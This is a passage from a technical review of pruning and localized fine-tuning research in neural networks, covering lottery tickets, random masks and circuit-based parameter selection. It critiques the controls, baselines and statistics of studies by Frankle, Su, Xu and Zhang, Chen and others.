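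They also inverted the scores, keeping the weights that each rule ranked lowest. Accuracy fell for magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow but stayed the same for GraSP, which casts doubt on the theory behind GraSP. This test would also suit localized fine-tuning. If the lowest-scoring components train as well as the highest-scoring ones, the scores are not useful for choosing where to train.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same conclusion about layers. They tested SNIP, GraSP and the original lottery-ticket procedure, which trains the whole network, keeps the largest weights, resets them to their initial values and trains again. Moving the kept weights to random positions within each layer did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Neither did computing the masks from images with scrambled pixels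 and random labels, then training on the real data. The three methods therefore used almost no information about the task, although they all compute their masks from training data.

If only the proportions matter, a simple formula should be able to replace the pruning rules. Su and colleagues made the share of weights kept in layer $l$ of an $L$-layer ResNet proportional to

$$(L-l+1)^2 + (L-l+1)$$

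and drew the kept weights at random. In a 32-layer network, layer 1 then keeps about four times as large a share as layer 17. For VGG19 they used a steeper version. With 90 percent of the weights of VGG19 removed, these random masks reached 93.77 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.66 for lottery tickets, 93.65 for SNIP and 93.70 for the unpruned network. With 98 percent removed, they still reached 92.45 percent, while SNIP fell to 81.37 percent and lottery tickets to 10 percent, which is chance level. SNIP and lottery tickets can leave some layers almost empty at such extremes, and the formula avoids this.

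Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer an explanation. They found that shuffling the mask within a layer, or drawing new initial values, barely changes the distribution of the remaining weights, so the network starts training in a statistically similar state.

### Masks whose individual weights matter

The 2020 results concern untrained networks, whereas localization methods analyze trained ones. Magnitude pruning of a trained network loses accuracy when the mask is randomized within each layer, so the choice of individual weights matters after training. Frankle and colleagues also applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning at progressively later points in training, each time followed by a full training schedule. Accuracy rose with later pruning, and the masks became more sensitive to shuffling. Random pruning gave the same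 accuracy whenever they applied it, so the gain didn't come from the extra training.

Su and colleagues found something similar for learning rate rewinding, a method that prunes the smallest weights of a trained network and continues training from the learned values. With 98 percent of a ResNet32's weights removed, it reached 90.83 percent accuracy, but only 88.52 percent when they shuffled the values of the surviving weights within each layer. Shuffling the values leaves the mask unchanged, so this test shows that it matters which surviving weight has which value, but gives less evidence about which weights the mask should keep. The mask-shuffling results of Frankle and colleagues are more direct evidence on that.

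*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) presents a method that finds masks dependent on individual weights even at or near initialization. Arora and Teuscher attribute the weakness of the earlier rules to scoring each weight separately. For example, if two weights do the same job, the network may be able to lose either but not both, and a rule that scores them one at a time may remove both. Concrete Ticket Search assigns each weight a probability of staying in the network. It freezes the weights and adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent to keep the pruned network's outputs close to those of the full network, then keeps the weights with the highest probabilities.

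Concrete Ticket Search reached 80.26 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1.44 percent of ResNet-20's weights left, compared with 70.18 percent for SynFlow and 67.73 percent for SNIP. Lottery-ticket rewinding, which repeats training and pruning many times, reached 80.90 percent but needed 3,058 epochs of computation, compared with 320 for Concrete Ticket Search.

Shuffling the Concrete Ticket Search masks within layers lowered accuracy, especially when few weights remained. The layer proportions were similar to those of the other non-random methods, so the advantage must come largely from the choice of individual weights. Arora and Teuscher usually search after a short period of training, but a version that searches untrained weights also lost accuracy under shuffling. This suggests that the failures of 2020 came from the scoring rules, not from a general limit on untrained networks. The evidence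 covers only image classification, with three runs per result, and the method isn't always the best. On ResNet-50 with 90 percent of the weights removed, it reached 66.3 percent accuracy, compared with 71.3 percent for lottery-ticket rewinding.

SNIP and Concrete Ticket Search both beat uniform random pruning, and only the layer-matched control tells them apart.

Matching a control to a localized subset layer by layer may not be enough if the localized subset is clustered within layers. SynFlow tends to remove entire neurons. At the highest pruning level that Frankle and colleagues examined for this, it removed 31 percent of the neurons in ResNet-20 and 69 percent in ResNet-18. Shuffling the masks reduced these figures to 1 and 3.5 percent. The shuffled masks were more spread out, which is probably why they did better at extreme sparsity. A localized subset made of whole attention heads is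 clustered in a similar way. Random heads from the same layers are a better control for it, because comparing it with single weights scattered over those layers mixes the effect of location with the effect of clustering.

### Searching for a mask is a form of training

Concrete Ticket Search chooses its mask by gradient descent, and some localization methods do the same. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the parameters that hold a newly learned skill. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base on 13 text-classification tasks. For each task they then built a hybrid, or grafted, model, which takes the fine-tuned values $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ inside a small region and the pretrained values $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ everywhere else:

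$$\bar\theta = M \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - M) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The search for the region $M$ started from the 0.001 percent of parameters that had moved most during fine-tuning. It then adjusted the mask with 100 gradient steps on the task loss, up to a limit of 0.01 percent of parameters, or fewer than 8,500. The grafted models recovered at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy. They scored 92.4 percent on the sentiment task SST-2, against 92.3 for the fully fine-tuned model. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, they scored 84.7 against 88.0. At small budgets, the learned regions did far better than random regions and regions of the most-moved parameters.

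This gap overstates how special the learned region is. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over the whole model, and nothing in that process makes a random ten-thousandth of the change useful by itself, so the random region fails almost regardless of where the skill is. An extra optimization step selected the learned region's parameters to work well together without the rest, so the comparison mixes the effect of location with the effect of that step.

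Arora and Teuscher describe a line of work on supermasks, which freezes a network's random initial weights and learns only which of them to keep. This search can find a subnetwork that performs well on the task. Since a random network has no skill to localize, the performance must come from the search.

A rough count shows why this is possible. Choosing 8,500 parameters out of 85 million allows

$$\log_2 \binom{85{,}000{,}000}{8{,}500} \approx 125{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

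of information in the choice alone, whereas the labels of 10,000 yes-or-no training examples contain at most 10,000 bits. The search of Panigrahi and colleagues uses much less than this capacity, because it takes few steps from a fixed start and chooses between only two values for each parameter. Even so, up to nine tenths of the final region can come from the search.

A mask found by optimization therefore needs a control that was optimized in the same way. One option is to permute the fine-tuning changes within each layer and run the same search on them, with the same data and number of steps. If the search finds a region that works about as well, it is good at finding regions in general, and the original region wasn't special. Another option is to train the learned region and several layer-matched random regions from the pretrained weights, so that each can adapt to its own limits.

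Panigrahi and colleagues did half of that second test. They trained the learned region from the pretrained weights and reached 92.2 percent on SST-2 and 87.4 on QNLI. Their main comparison, BitFit, trains only the bias terms, about 0.1 percent of the model, and scored slightly higher, at 92.4 and 87.8. They did not include a random region of the same size in this comparison, so the scores can't show that the learned region is a better place to train. The learned region did have a lower calibration error (the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) on QNLI, at 2.0 percent against 8.1 for BitFit and 10.2 for full fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that the region suits the task, which may be right, but biases differ from the region in both number and type.

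After fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a very common optimizer, no small region worked well, but one did when training included a small penalty on the total movement of the weights. The location of a learned skill therefore depends partly on how training spread its changes.

They also trained one model on eight tasks together and found that the regions for different tasks hardly overlapped, but randomly chosen regions this small would hardly overlap either. The regions for similar tasks overlapped somewhat more than those for dissimilar tasks, and grafting one task's region helped mainly that task and a few related ones. These results are stronger evidence that the regions are task-specific.

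### Fine-tuning random subsets of a pretrained model

If localized subsets have to beat random ones, it matters how well random ones perform. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, note that earlier research usually treated random masks as a weak baseline. They chose each trainable weight independently with a fixed probability, kept the mask constant during training, and tuned the learning rate for each budget. They used three sizes of OPT, a family of language models, and applied the masks only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Training used 1,000 examples from each of 11 datasets. The table gives scores averaged over the datasets.

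| Trained parameters | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA (0.235%, 0.120% and 0.051%) | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

On OPT-13b, training a random 0.1 percent of the parameters did as well as full fine-tuning and LoRA. Cutting the subset to 0.001 percent, from about 13 million parameters to about 130,000, lowered performance by only 0.7 points. The same cut lowered it by 4.2 points on OPT-1.3b and by 5.0 points on OPT-125m, where it left only about 1,250 parameters.

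Averages over many tasks can hide differences between masks. On WSC, a pronoun-resolution task, LoRA scored exactly 63.5 on all three models, so each model probably gave the same answer to every question. We can't use tasks like that to judge which parameters to train. On SQuAD, where the model generates answers to questions about a passage, the smallest model's score fell from 61.6 to 41.9 as the random subset shrank from 0.1 to 0.001 percent of the parameters.

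How well random subsets compare with full fine-tuning also depends on the amount of training data. With 1,000 examples of MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, training a random 0.01 percent of OPT-1.3b's parameters scored 68.8, slightly more than the 67.6 of full fine-tuning. With all 27,300 examples, the same fraction scored 74.5 and full fine-tuning scored 81.2. Xu and Zhang describe random masking as robust to the size of the training set. That holds for a random 0.1 percent, which scored 80.1 with all the examples, but much less for the smaller subsets.

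These results depended on much larger learning rates than usual. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on SST-2, the best rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, 0.001 for a random 0.1 percent of parameters, 0.01 for 0.01 percent and 0.05 for 0.001 percent. The smallest subset scored 95.5, against 94.7 for full fine-tuning, with a rate 50,000 times as high. Using a single rate would distort a comparison here far more than in the fine-tuning experiments of Ilin and colleagues, where the best rates differed only tenfold. Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024) similarly report, in *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, that networks with pruned weights and dense networks have different best training settings.

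Xu and Zhang also trained masks made of whole columns of the weight matrices. These did worse than scattered random masks at equal budgets, and their accuracy fell faster as the budget shrank. This is the fine-tuning counterpart of SynFlow's problem with whole neurons. A localized set of components could therefore do worse than scattered random weights even if the localization is correct.

Rios and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, tested a similar method, Sparse Random Parameter Adaptation (SpaRTA), and found it competitive with LoRA at a similar number of trainable parameters. They conclude that this number matters more than the form of the update. The OPT results only partly support this view, which is the budget explanation from the first section. On OPT-13b, changing the number of trainable parameters a hundredfold hardly mattered, and column masks did worse than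 scattered masks with the same number. Ilin and colleagues also found gaps of several points between subsets of equal size in their smaller model, although from single runs.

Rios and colleagues report that training fewer parameters reduces overfitting until training and validation loss fall together, and that the model underfits if the budget shrinks further. They could find the best budget only by compute-intensive trial and error. Reduced overfitting is therefore one way a small budget alone could make a subset do better than full fine-tuning.

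Random subsets can also work in reinforcement learning, at least for a small model. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) trained 20 random subsets of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, each with 1 percent of the parameters, on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and on an alphabetical sorting task, with rewards for answers that a program can check. The subsets matched or exceeded full fine-tuning. The training seed stayed fixed, so the differences between the 20 runs come from the masks. A localized subset should have to outperform a range of random subsets like this one. Random subsets failed in another reinforcement learning experiment, which a later section covers.

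### Why random subsets can be enough

One proposed reason is that fine-tuning tasks have a low intrinsic dimension. Suppose that training could change all $d$ weights only through a short vector $z$ of $k$ numbers:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + Pz$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $k$ at which training $z$ alone comes close to full performance. Xu and Zhang cite earlier work by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who set the threshold at 90 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning and found that pretrained language models have low intrinsic dimensions.

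Training along randomly chosen directions can work because the larger the set of good solutions, the fewer random directions it takes to reach one. If a model has three weights and its good solutions form a plane, a random line through the starting point will almost certainly cross that plane, so one random direction is enough. If the good solutions form only a line, a random line will almost certainly miss it, but a random plane will cross it. Pretraining seems to leave a model with very many good solutions nearby for common tasks. A random mask is a special case in which each direction is a single weight, though the results don't transfer exactly, because a random projection moves all weights at once.

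But the crossing point may lie far from the start, and this explains the learning rates. Suppose a model's output is the sum of 10,000 weights, and training has to raise it by 1. If all the weights can change, each has to move by 0.0001, and the total distance is 0.01. If only 100 can change, each has to move by 0.01, and the distance is 0.1. With a squared-error loss, the largest curvature equals the number of trainable weights, and gradient descent is stable for learning rates below 2 divided by that number, which is 0.0002 for the full model and 0.02 for the masked one. At a rate of 0.0001, the full model closes the whole gap in one step, while the masked model closes 1 percent of it per step. At a rate of 0.01, which is still stable for the masked model, it also closes the gap in one step.

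Xu and Zhang prove a more general version for linear regression with many more weights than examples. If a share $p$ of the weights is trainable, the eigenvalues that determine the curvature shrink to about $p$ times their original size. The largest stable learning rate then grows by a factor of about $1/p$, and solutions tend to lie further from the starting weights. Measurements on language models agreed, with sparser masks giving flatter losses and more distant solutions. Small learning rates caught up when training ran longer, so their low scores came from slow optimization, not poor generalization. The proof covers only linear models, and neither it nor the geometric picture shows which weights are best to train. A later section discusses another explanation, based on how well the gradients from different examples agree.

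### A high floor for localization claims

On OPT-13b with 1,000 examples per task, training a random 0.1 percent of the parameters matches full fine-tuning. A localized subset of that size that also matches full fine-tuning has so far done no better than this random baseline. Random subsets do worse in some other settings, so each study has to measure its own random baseline.

Good results from random subsets don't rule out a better subset. If 20 random masks all score below some level, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 14 percent of all masks reach it. A sample that small would almost never include a one-in-a-million mask. Arora and Teuscher's search found such rare masks, since shuffled versions with the same layer proportions did worse.

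If random subsets already match full fine-tuning and the task leaves no room for a higher score, a better subset cannot outperform them on the target task. Its advantage should be easier to see where random subsets start to fail. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, this happened with small models, with budgets near 0.001 percent, and with full training sets on harder tasks such as MultiRC.

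## Head-to-head fine-tuning comparisons of located and control subsets

The most direct test of a localization is to train the localized subset and other subsets of the same size, from the same starting model on the same data, and compare the results. Studies from 2026 that ran this test got different results. In one, localization beat random selection but lost to a rule that takes 19 seconds to run. It tied with random selection in another and won by a wide margin in a third. The results differ partly because of which controls the researchers chose and partly because of how well they trained each subset.

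### Activation patching against four cheaper rules

Ha Xuan and colleagues used the widest set of controls. In their Swahili extraction task, the model had to return people, organizations, places and dates in JSON, with each item's type and its start and end character positions. They trained LoRA matrices in Ministral-8B for one epoch on 1,024 examples and tested on 200, with about 15 million trainable parameters for every selection rule. The main score, span+type F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model finds more of the right items with the right types and adds fewer wrong ones.

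The paper's own rule, MechSparse-C, starts from the patching score described in the first section. To catch components that restore the answer only when patched together, it also patches up to eight sets of one or two components in each layer and mixes the results into the single-component scores with a weight of 0.4. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs for the main score. "Exact format" is the share of outputs with the expected keys and value types.

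| Selection rule | Span+type F1 | Exact format | Valid JSON | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | 0.539 ± 0.004 | 0.718 | 0.837 | 0.202 |
| MechSparse-C (patching) | 0.511 ± 0.003 | 0.673 | 0.813 | 0.208 |
| Magnitude | 0.496 ± 0.057 | 0.677 | 0.820 | 0.204 |
| Random | 0.433 ± 0.034 | 0.595 | 0.808 | 0.195 |
| Gradient (Fisher) | 0.338 ± 0.045 | 0.480 | 0.790 | 0.198 |

The rules were compared by pooling the 600 predictions from the three runs and resampling them 2,000 times, using the same examples for both rules each time. MechSparse-C beat random selection by 0.079, with a 95 percent interval from 0.049 to 0.107, and beat the Fisher subset by 0.174, with an interval from 0.136 to 0.210. Its lead of 0.015 over magnitude could be chance, since the interval runs from −0.011 to 0.042. It trailed activation norm by 0.028, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.048.

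These intervals reflect only the choice of test examples. If we treat the three training runs as the unit instead, patching's lead over random selection is about four standard errors, but the p-value is still about 0.06 because three runs estimate the spread poorly. Its deficit against activation norm is almost ten standard errors, with a p-value well below 0.01. So the evidence that patching loses to activation norm is stronger than the evidence that it beats random selection. Even if every run used a new random mask, the rank test from the second section can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three draws.

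The gradient subset came last, 0.095 below random selection. Ilin and colleagues had to use a lower learning rate for such a subset than for random weights, but Ha Xuan and colleagues trained every mask at the same rate, 0.0002. That rate may have been too high for the gradient subset, so its low score is weak evidence for patching. Another possible reason for the low score is that the Fisher score favors parameters whose gradients are large but change sign between examples.

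In the 100 minutes that patching takes, a practitioner could train with seven to ten random masks and keep the one that scores best on validation data. If random scores follow a normal distribution with the mean and spread in the table, the best of ten would score about 0.485. MechSparse-C scores higher, at 0.511, but activation norm reaches 0.539 in a fraction of the time.

### Whether patching found content or format

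Ha Xuan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the mismatch described in the first section. Their patching pairs target content, but the main score also depends on format. Components that write brackets, keys and type labels are active on every prompt, so selecting by activation norm picks them out.

The results support the activation-norm account better than the patching account. On span F1, the measure of content, MechSparse-C scored 0.208 and activation norm 0.202, a gap of at most half a standard deviation. All five rules scored between 0.195 and 0.208.

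MechSparse-C's lead over random selection came mostly from the format. Of 600 outputs per method, 488 were valid JSON with MechSparse-C and 485 with random selection. But 403 outputs with MechSparse-C had the required basic structure, a list of entities that each have a text and a type, compared with 300 for random selection. Patching therefore seems to have chosen places where the model learned the format more quickly, although the pairs were meant to isolate content. Activation norm produced the basic structure in fewer outputs than MechSparse-C (384, p = 0.027) but did better on the stricter format check and on the main score.

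Span F1 is also hard to interpret. The paper defines it as a score for correct character spans, and span+type F1 as a score that also requires the correct type. Span+type F1 should therefore be lower, but it is higher in every row of the table. For random selection, span+type F1 is 0.433 and span F1 is 0.195. The two scores probably match spans differently, for example one by character position and the other by text. Language models are bad at counting characters, so span F1 may partly measure how well the model counts.

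Three mixtures of activation and patching scores reached 0.490 or 0.491 in single runs, below both MechSparse-C and activation norm. A simpler score, which ranks components by how strongly they react to the difference between clean and corrupted inputs, had the highest span F1 (0.225) and the most valid JSON (0.855), but reached 0.486 on the main score, also in one run. Ha Xuan and colleagues advise using activation norm for tasks with a fixed output format. They hypothesize that patching suits tasks in which content matters most, but acknowledge that they have no task on which it performed best.

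### A larger budget and a translation task

The order changed when 1 percent of the parameters, about 60 million, were trainable. Magnitude selection scored 0.614, activation norm 0.604, random selection 0.600 and MechSparse-C 0.583. Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that a larger budget lets the magnitude and activation rules cover more of the components that maintain the format, which leaves less for patching to add.

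The 1 percent experiment ran each selection rule only once, and the results differed by at most 0.031, which is less than the standard deviation between random runs in the main experiment. It also used a looser prompt and an older parameter count that did not correct for key and value matrices shared between heads, so the masks may not have had equal budgets. The experiment gives no evidence that patching helps at this budget, but it can't show that random selection is better.

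The other task was translation from English to Swahili, also at 1 percent and with one run per rule. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 11.04 for random selection, 11.17 for MechSparse-C, 11.28 for magnitude and 11.33 for activation norm. Every interval for a difference included zero. The interval for MechSparse-C minus random selection ran from −0.59 to 0.81, so the test could have missed a real gain of half a point.

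Ha Xuan and colleagues offer two explanations for this tie. Activation norm may lose its advantage because translation has no rigid format, or the model may have learned the task too poorly for the choice of parameters to matter. A BLEU near 11 makes the second explanation plausible. No second run supports either explanation, and the gradient subset is missing from both 1 percent experiments.

### Circuits that move during training

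Chen and colleagues trained 800 circuit components of Mistral-7B on arithmetic and found no substantial advantage over training 800 random ones. Each component was a single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one attention head. The model has roughly 4,000 components, so each subset contained about a fifth of them. On four further tasks, including sentiment classification and Boolean expressions, training either subset again did better than training the full model.

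They attribute the tie to circuits moving during training, which can leave a task relying on frozen components. To measure this movement, they estimate how much intervening on each connection changes the output, both before and after training, and sum the absolute differences between the two estimates. They call the scaled sum circuit distance.

The distance was larger for attention than for MLP blocks. For induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, it was 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ for MLP blocks. For the fact-recall dataset zsRE, it was 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.41 × 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits for skills, which rely on attention, move a lot, while circuits for knowledge, which rely on MLP blocks, mostly stay in place. They describe the change in MLP blocks during skill training as negligible, although it is about twice as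 large as the change during knowledge training.

Part of this movement could be measurement error. Chen and colleagues also extracted circuits from two random fifths of the same data and correlated the rankings of the connections. For induction, the correlation was 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for MLP blocks, so attention, which moved most, was also measured less consistently. A useful baseline would be the distance between two circuits extracted from the same untrained model with different data, but their distances start from zero before training and don't include it. The distance also sums over connections without dividing by their number, which could inflate the result for attention because attention heads have far more matrices than MLP blocks.

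Even when the target task contained only examples the model already answered correctly, the attention distance was between 0.80 and 1.06, and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. Training therefore changed the measured circuit when there was nothing to learn on the target task. This supports the claim that circuits change, but it doesn't show that the changes are improvements that a mask would block.

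The explanation predicts that circuits should outperform random subsets as they get larger, because a larger circuit should include more of the components that become important later. Chen and colleagues write that this happens, but the results in their appendix don't support it. They trained nine sizes of mask on arithmetic, from 500 to 4,000 components. Target accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.76 for circuits and between 0.72 and 0.75 for random subsets. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, the task they wanted to preserve, was between 0.24 and 0.27 for both.

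These results also raise a problem for the budget explanation. A mask with 4,000 components covers nearly the whole model, so training it should give about the same result as full training. Yet the largest masks were about as accurate as those with 500 components, while full training did clearly worse than both masks in the main experiment. Either the few frozen matrices matter a great deal, or the full-training run differed from the masked runs in some other way.

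The tie with random components on arithmetic probably doesn't depend on the localization method. The main experiments used Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. In a separate comparison, training the circuit found by edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method, gave about the same accuracy on arithmetic as Edge Pruning (0.73 and 0.74). On predicting gendered pronouns, edge attribution patching reached 0.91, compared with 0.84 for Edge Pruning, so there is more room for a better circuit on that task.

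### Small gaps on a knowledge task

Other researchers have reported large advantages for localization in unlearning and knowledge editing. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because these applications involve knowledge, whose circuits hardly change, so an old circuit still happens to be a good guide. They tested this by making Mistral-7B unlearn both the induction skill and WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology. They measured forgetting as 1 minus the accuracy on the unlearned task, and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

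| Task | Trained components | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| WMDP-Bio | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

On WMDP-Bio, the circuit beat random components by 0.020 in forgetting and 0.016 in retention. On induction, the gaps were 0.003 and 0.008. The pattern is in the predicted direction, but the whole argument depends on a difference of about two points on one knowledge task. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two separate accuracies at this level would be about 0.02, as large as the gap.

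Chen and colleagues report that results over five seeds stayed within a narrow interval, but give no interval for these numbers. When they trained on induction alone, the fully trained model's accuracy over its last six epochs was 0.29, 0.64, 0.38, 0.79, 0.66 and 0.88. A difference of 0.02 between two such runs could therefore depend on the epoch at which training stopped.

Training only the circuit had a clearer advantage over full training on the skill task, induction, than on the knowledge task, WMDP-Bio. On induction, it improved both forgetting and retention. On WMDP-Bio, it produced more forgetting but slightly less retention, so full training might have matched it at a different stopping point. If old circuits guide knowledge updates well, we would expect the clearer advantage to be on WMDP-Bio.

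The random control may also be weaker evidence for knowledge tasks because it overlaps with the circuit. Chen and colleagues found that the zsRE circuit included 56 percent of the model's MLP matrices. A random subset with the same share of MLP matrices would contain, on average, 56 percent of the circuit's MLP matrices, which hold most of the trainable weights. A small gap between the circuit and the random subset could therefore hide a real effect of location. Testing the claim properly would take several knowledge tasks and several skill tasks, with many random subsets for each.

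Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, extracted the circuit from the result, and then trained only that circuit from the original weights. Using this circuit as the mask gave better results on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA than the other masks. The method is not useful in practice, because it requires the full fine-tuning that a mask is supposed to avoid. It also needs a control, because the mask contains information from the full training run. A subset made of the weights that moved most during that run would show whether the circuit analysis adds anything.

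### Predicting where the circuit will be

Three of the same researchers then tried to predict the later circuit without training the model fully. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, begin with a short trial run on 1 percent of the training data, for one epoch and at 1 percent of the normal learning rate. The trial changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, which they take as the direction of training. They then estimate how important each component would be if training continued $K$ times as far in that direction:

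$$\hat E_a = E_a(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\left[S_a(\theta) + S_a(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Here $E_a$ is the current importance of component $a$, estimated by multiplying the difference between its clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the output. $S_a$ is the rate at which that importance changes as the weights change. The formula averages the rates at the start and end of the extrapolated path and multiplies the average by the path's length.

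Suppose a component has an importance of 0.10 now, and training raises it by 0.02 per step at the start of ten steps and 0.04 per step at the end. The average rate is 0.03, so its predicted importance is 0.10 + 0.03 × 10, or 0.40. Another component that starts at 0.30 and gains only 0.005 per step would end at 0.35, so it ranks higher than the first by current importance but lower by predicted importance. Because the right number of steps, $K$, is unknown, Chen and colleagues average the prediction over ten random values of $K$.

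They use the ranking to choose the top 20 percent of individual weights, which they train while freezing the rest. They also use it in a LoRA version that adapts every matrix but gives higher-ranked matrices a larger inner dimension, from 1 to 32 with an average of 8. Every matrix in the LoRA version therefore gets some trainable parameters, and only the number varies. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy on Boolean expressions and its average accuracy on arithmetic problems with two to five digits.

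| Selection | Boolean, weights | Arithmetic, weights | Boolean, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Localized before training | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Localized after the trial run | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On arithmetic, ordinary localization before training beat random selection by 12 points for individual weights and 7 points for LoRA. The earlier study found a tie with the same model, also training on arithmetic, but it trained whole matrices and tried to preserve a second task. Either difference could matter. On Boolean expressions, localization before training did no better than random selection.

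Most of the improvement on arithmetic came from the trial run. For individual weights, the gain over random selection was 55 points. Localizing before training accounted for 12, localizing after the trial run for another 31, and the extrapolation for the last 12. The extrapolation mattered more on harder problems, where accuracy with the other two forms of localization fell steeply as the numbers grew to seven digits or the calculations to six steps.

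These gaps are large, but full training scored only 15.7 percent on the arithmetic questions. Each question has seven options, so guessing scores about 14 percent. A model that remains at chance after three epochs with 10,000 examples per subtask was probably trained with unsuitable settings. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method. The best rate differs between masks, so some of the differences in the table could come from how well each subset trains at that rate.

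A plain gradient subset would be the most direct control for testing the extrapolation. Chen and colleagues found that, for their top-ranked components, the present importance $E_a(\theta)$ was at least ten times smaller than the extrapolated part of the score. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how the trial run changes the model, and hardly on the original circuit. Selecting the weights that moved most in the trial run, or those with the largest loss gradients on the same 1 percent of data, would be simpler and might work as well. Chen and colleagues do compare their method with published gradient-based methods, such as WAGLE, which scored 66.4 on arithmetic, but these methods were designed for other purposes, and the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

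Even the predicted circuits mostly differ from the ones that full fine-tuning produces. On four small language tasks, 28 to 36 percent of the 50 most important predicted components were also in the top 50 after full fine-tuning, compared with 18 to 24 percent for components localized before training. If a predicted circuit still trains nearly perfectly on arithmetic, an exact match to the later circuit can't be necessary.

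The method also uses more information than the trial run provides. To find a good range for $K$, Chen and colleagues compared their predictions with the circuit of the fully fine-tuned model. Tasks the model could hardly do at first needed values between 10 and 80, and tasks it already did well needed values below about 10. They offer a small trained predictor of $K$ as an alternative to this search, but they trained it on the overlap with fully fine-tuned models too.

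The random control keeps the same distribution of LoRA dimensions as the proposed method. Their total parameter counts match only if the control also shuffles dimensions separately within heads and within MLP blocks. In Mistral-7B, each LoRA dimension adds about 4,200 parameters for one head's query matrix and about 18,400 for an MLP matrix. If the predicted ranking favors MLP matrices, a control that shuffles dimensions across all matrices would train fewer parameters than the proposed method.

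The comparison with random selection gives only target accuracy, so we can't tell whether the predicted subset preserved other abilities better than a random one. For both versions of the method, the language understanding scores differ by exactly 10 points between the main results and this comparison (86.31 against 96.31, and 87.55 against 97.55). One table probably contains a copying error, so the table above omits the language understanding column.

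### What a circuit mask contains

In these comparisons, a "circuit" can be just a set of high-scoring components. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes how CircuitKIT, the toolkit mentioned in the first section, builds a mask for selective fine-tuning. It ranks attention heads and MLP components by score, takes the top share the user specifies, and converts them into positions in the weight matrices. The user then freezes all other weights or attaches LoRA only at those positions.

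This mask leaves out the connections between components, which distinguish a circuit from a list of components. The scores also usually come from gradients. The recommended method multiplies the difference between clean and corrupted activations by a gradient averaged over several points between the two. The mask is therefore close to a gradient-attribution subset of whole components. If it performed the same as a random subset, that would be evidence against the ranking of components, but little evidence about whether the model contains a circuit for the task.

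Seth and colleagues designed the fine-tuning comparison to use a random selection with the same budget, full training, and LoRA with a matched budget. For pruning, they also compare circuit scores with weight magnitude and a gradient estimate of the loss, which would be equally useful controls for fine-tuning. To check a circuit itself, CircuitKIT compares it with random and magnitude selections of equal size, but this tests only whether the chosen components reproduce the model's current behavior, not whether they are good places to train.

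Seth and colleagues use a single seed in their intervention studies. The toolkit can rerun circuit discovery on new samples of the data and measure how much an intervention's result varies, but they leave doing this at scale to future work. Until that is done, a tie or a gap in these studies could be due to the particular circuit found in one discovery run.

### Which controls are missing

The table applies the five criteria from the second section to the three comparisons with published scores.

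| Criterion | Ha Xuan and colleagues, 0.25 percent budget | *Navigating by Old Maps* | *Beyond Static Interpretability* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of trainable parameters | Yes, with shared matrices counted once | Same number of components and same attention-to-MLP ratio | Yes for weights, uncertain for LoRA |
| Control matched by layer and component type | No | By component type only | Not reported |
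| Several random draws with equal training runs | At most three | Five seeds, spread not given | Number of draws not given |
| Magnitude and gradient subsets | Both, and activation norm | Neither in the main comparison | Neither in the main comparison |
| Learning rate and length tuned for each mask | No | For each dataset only | No |

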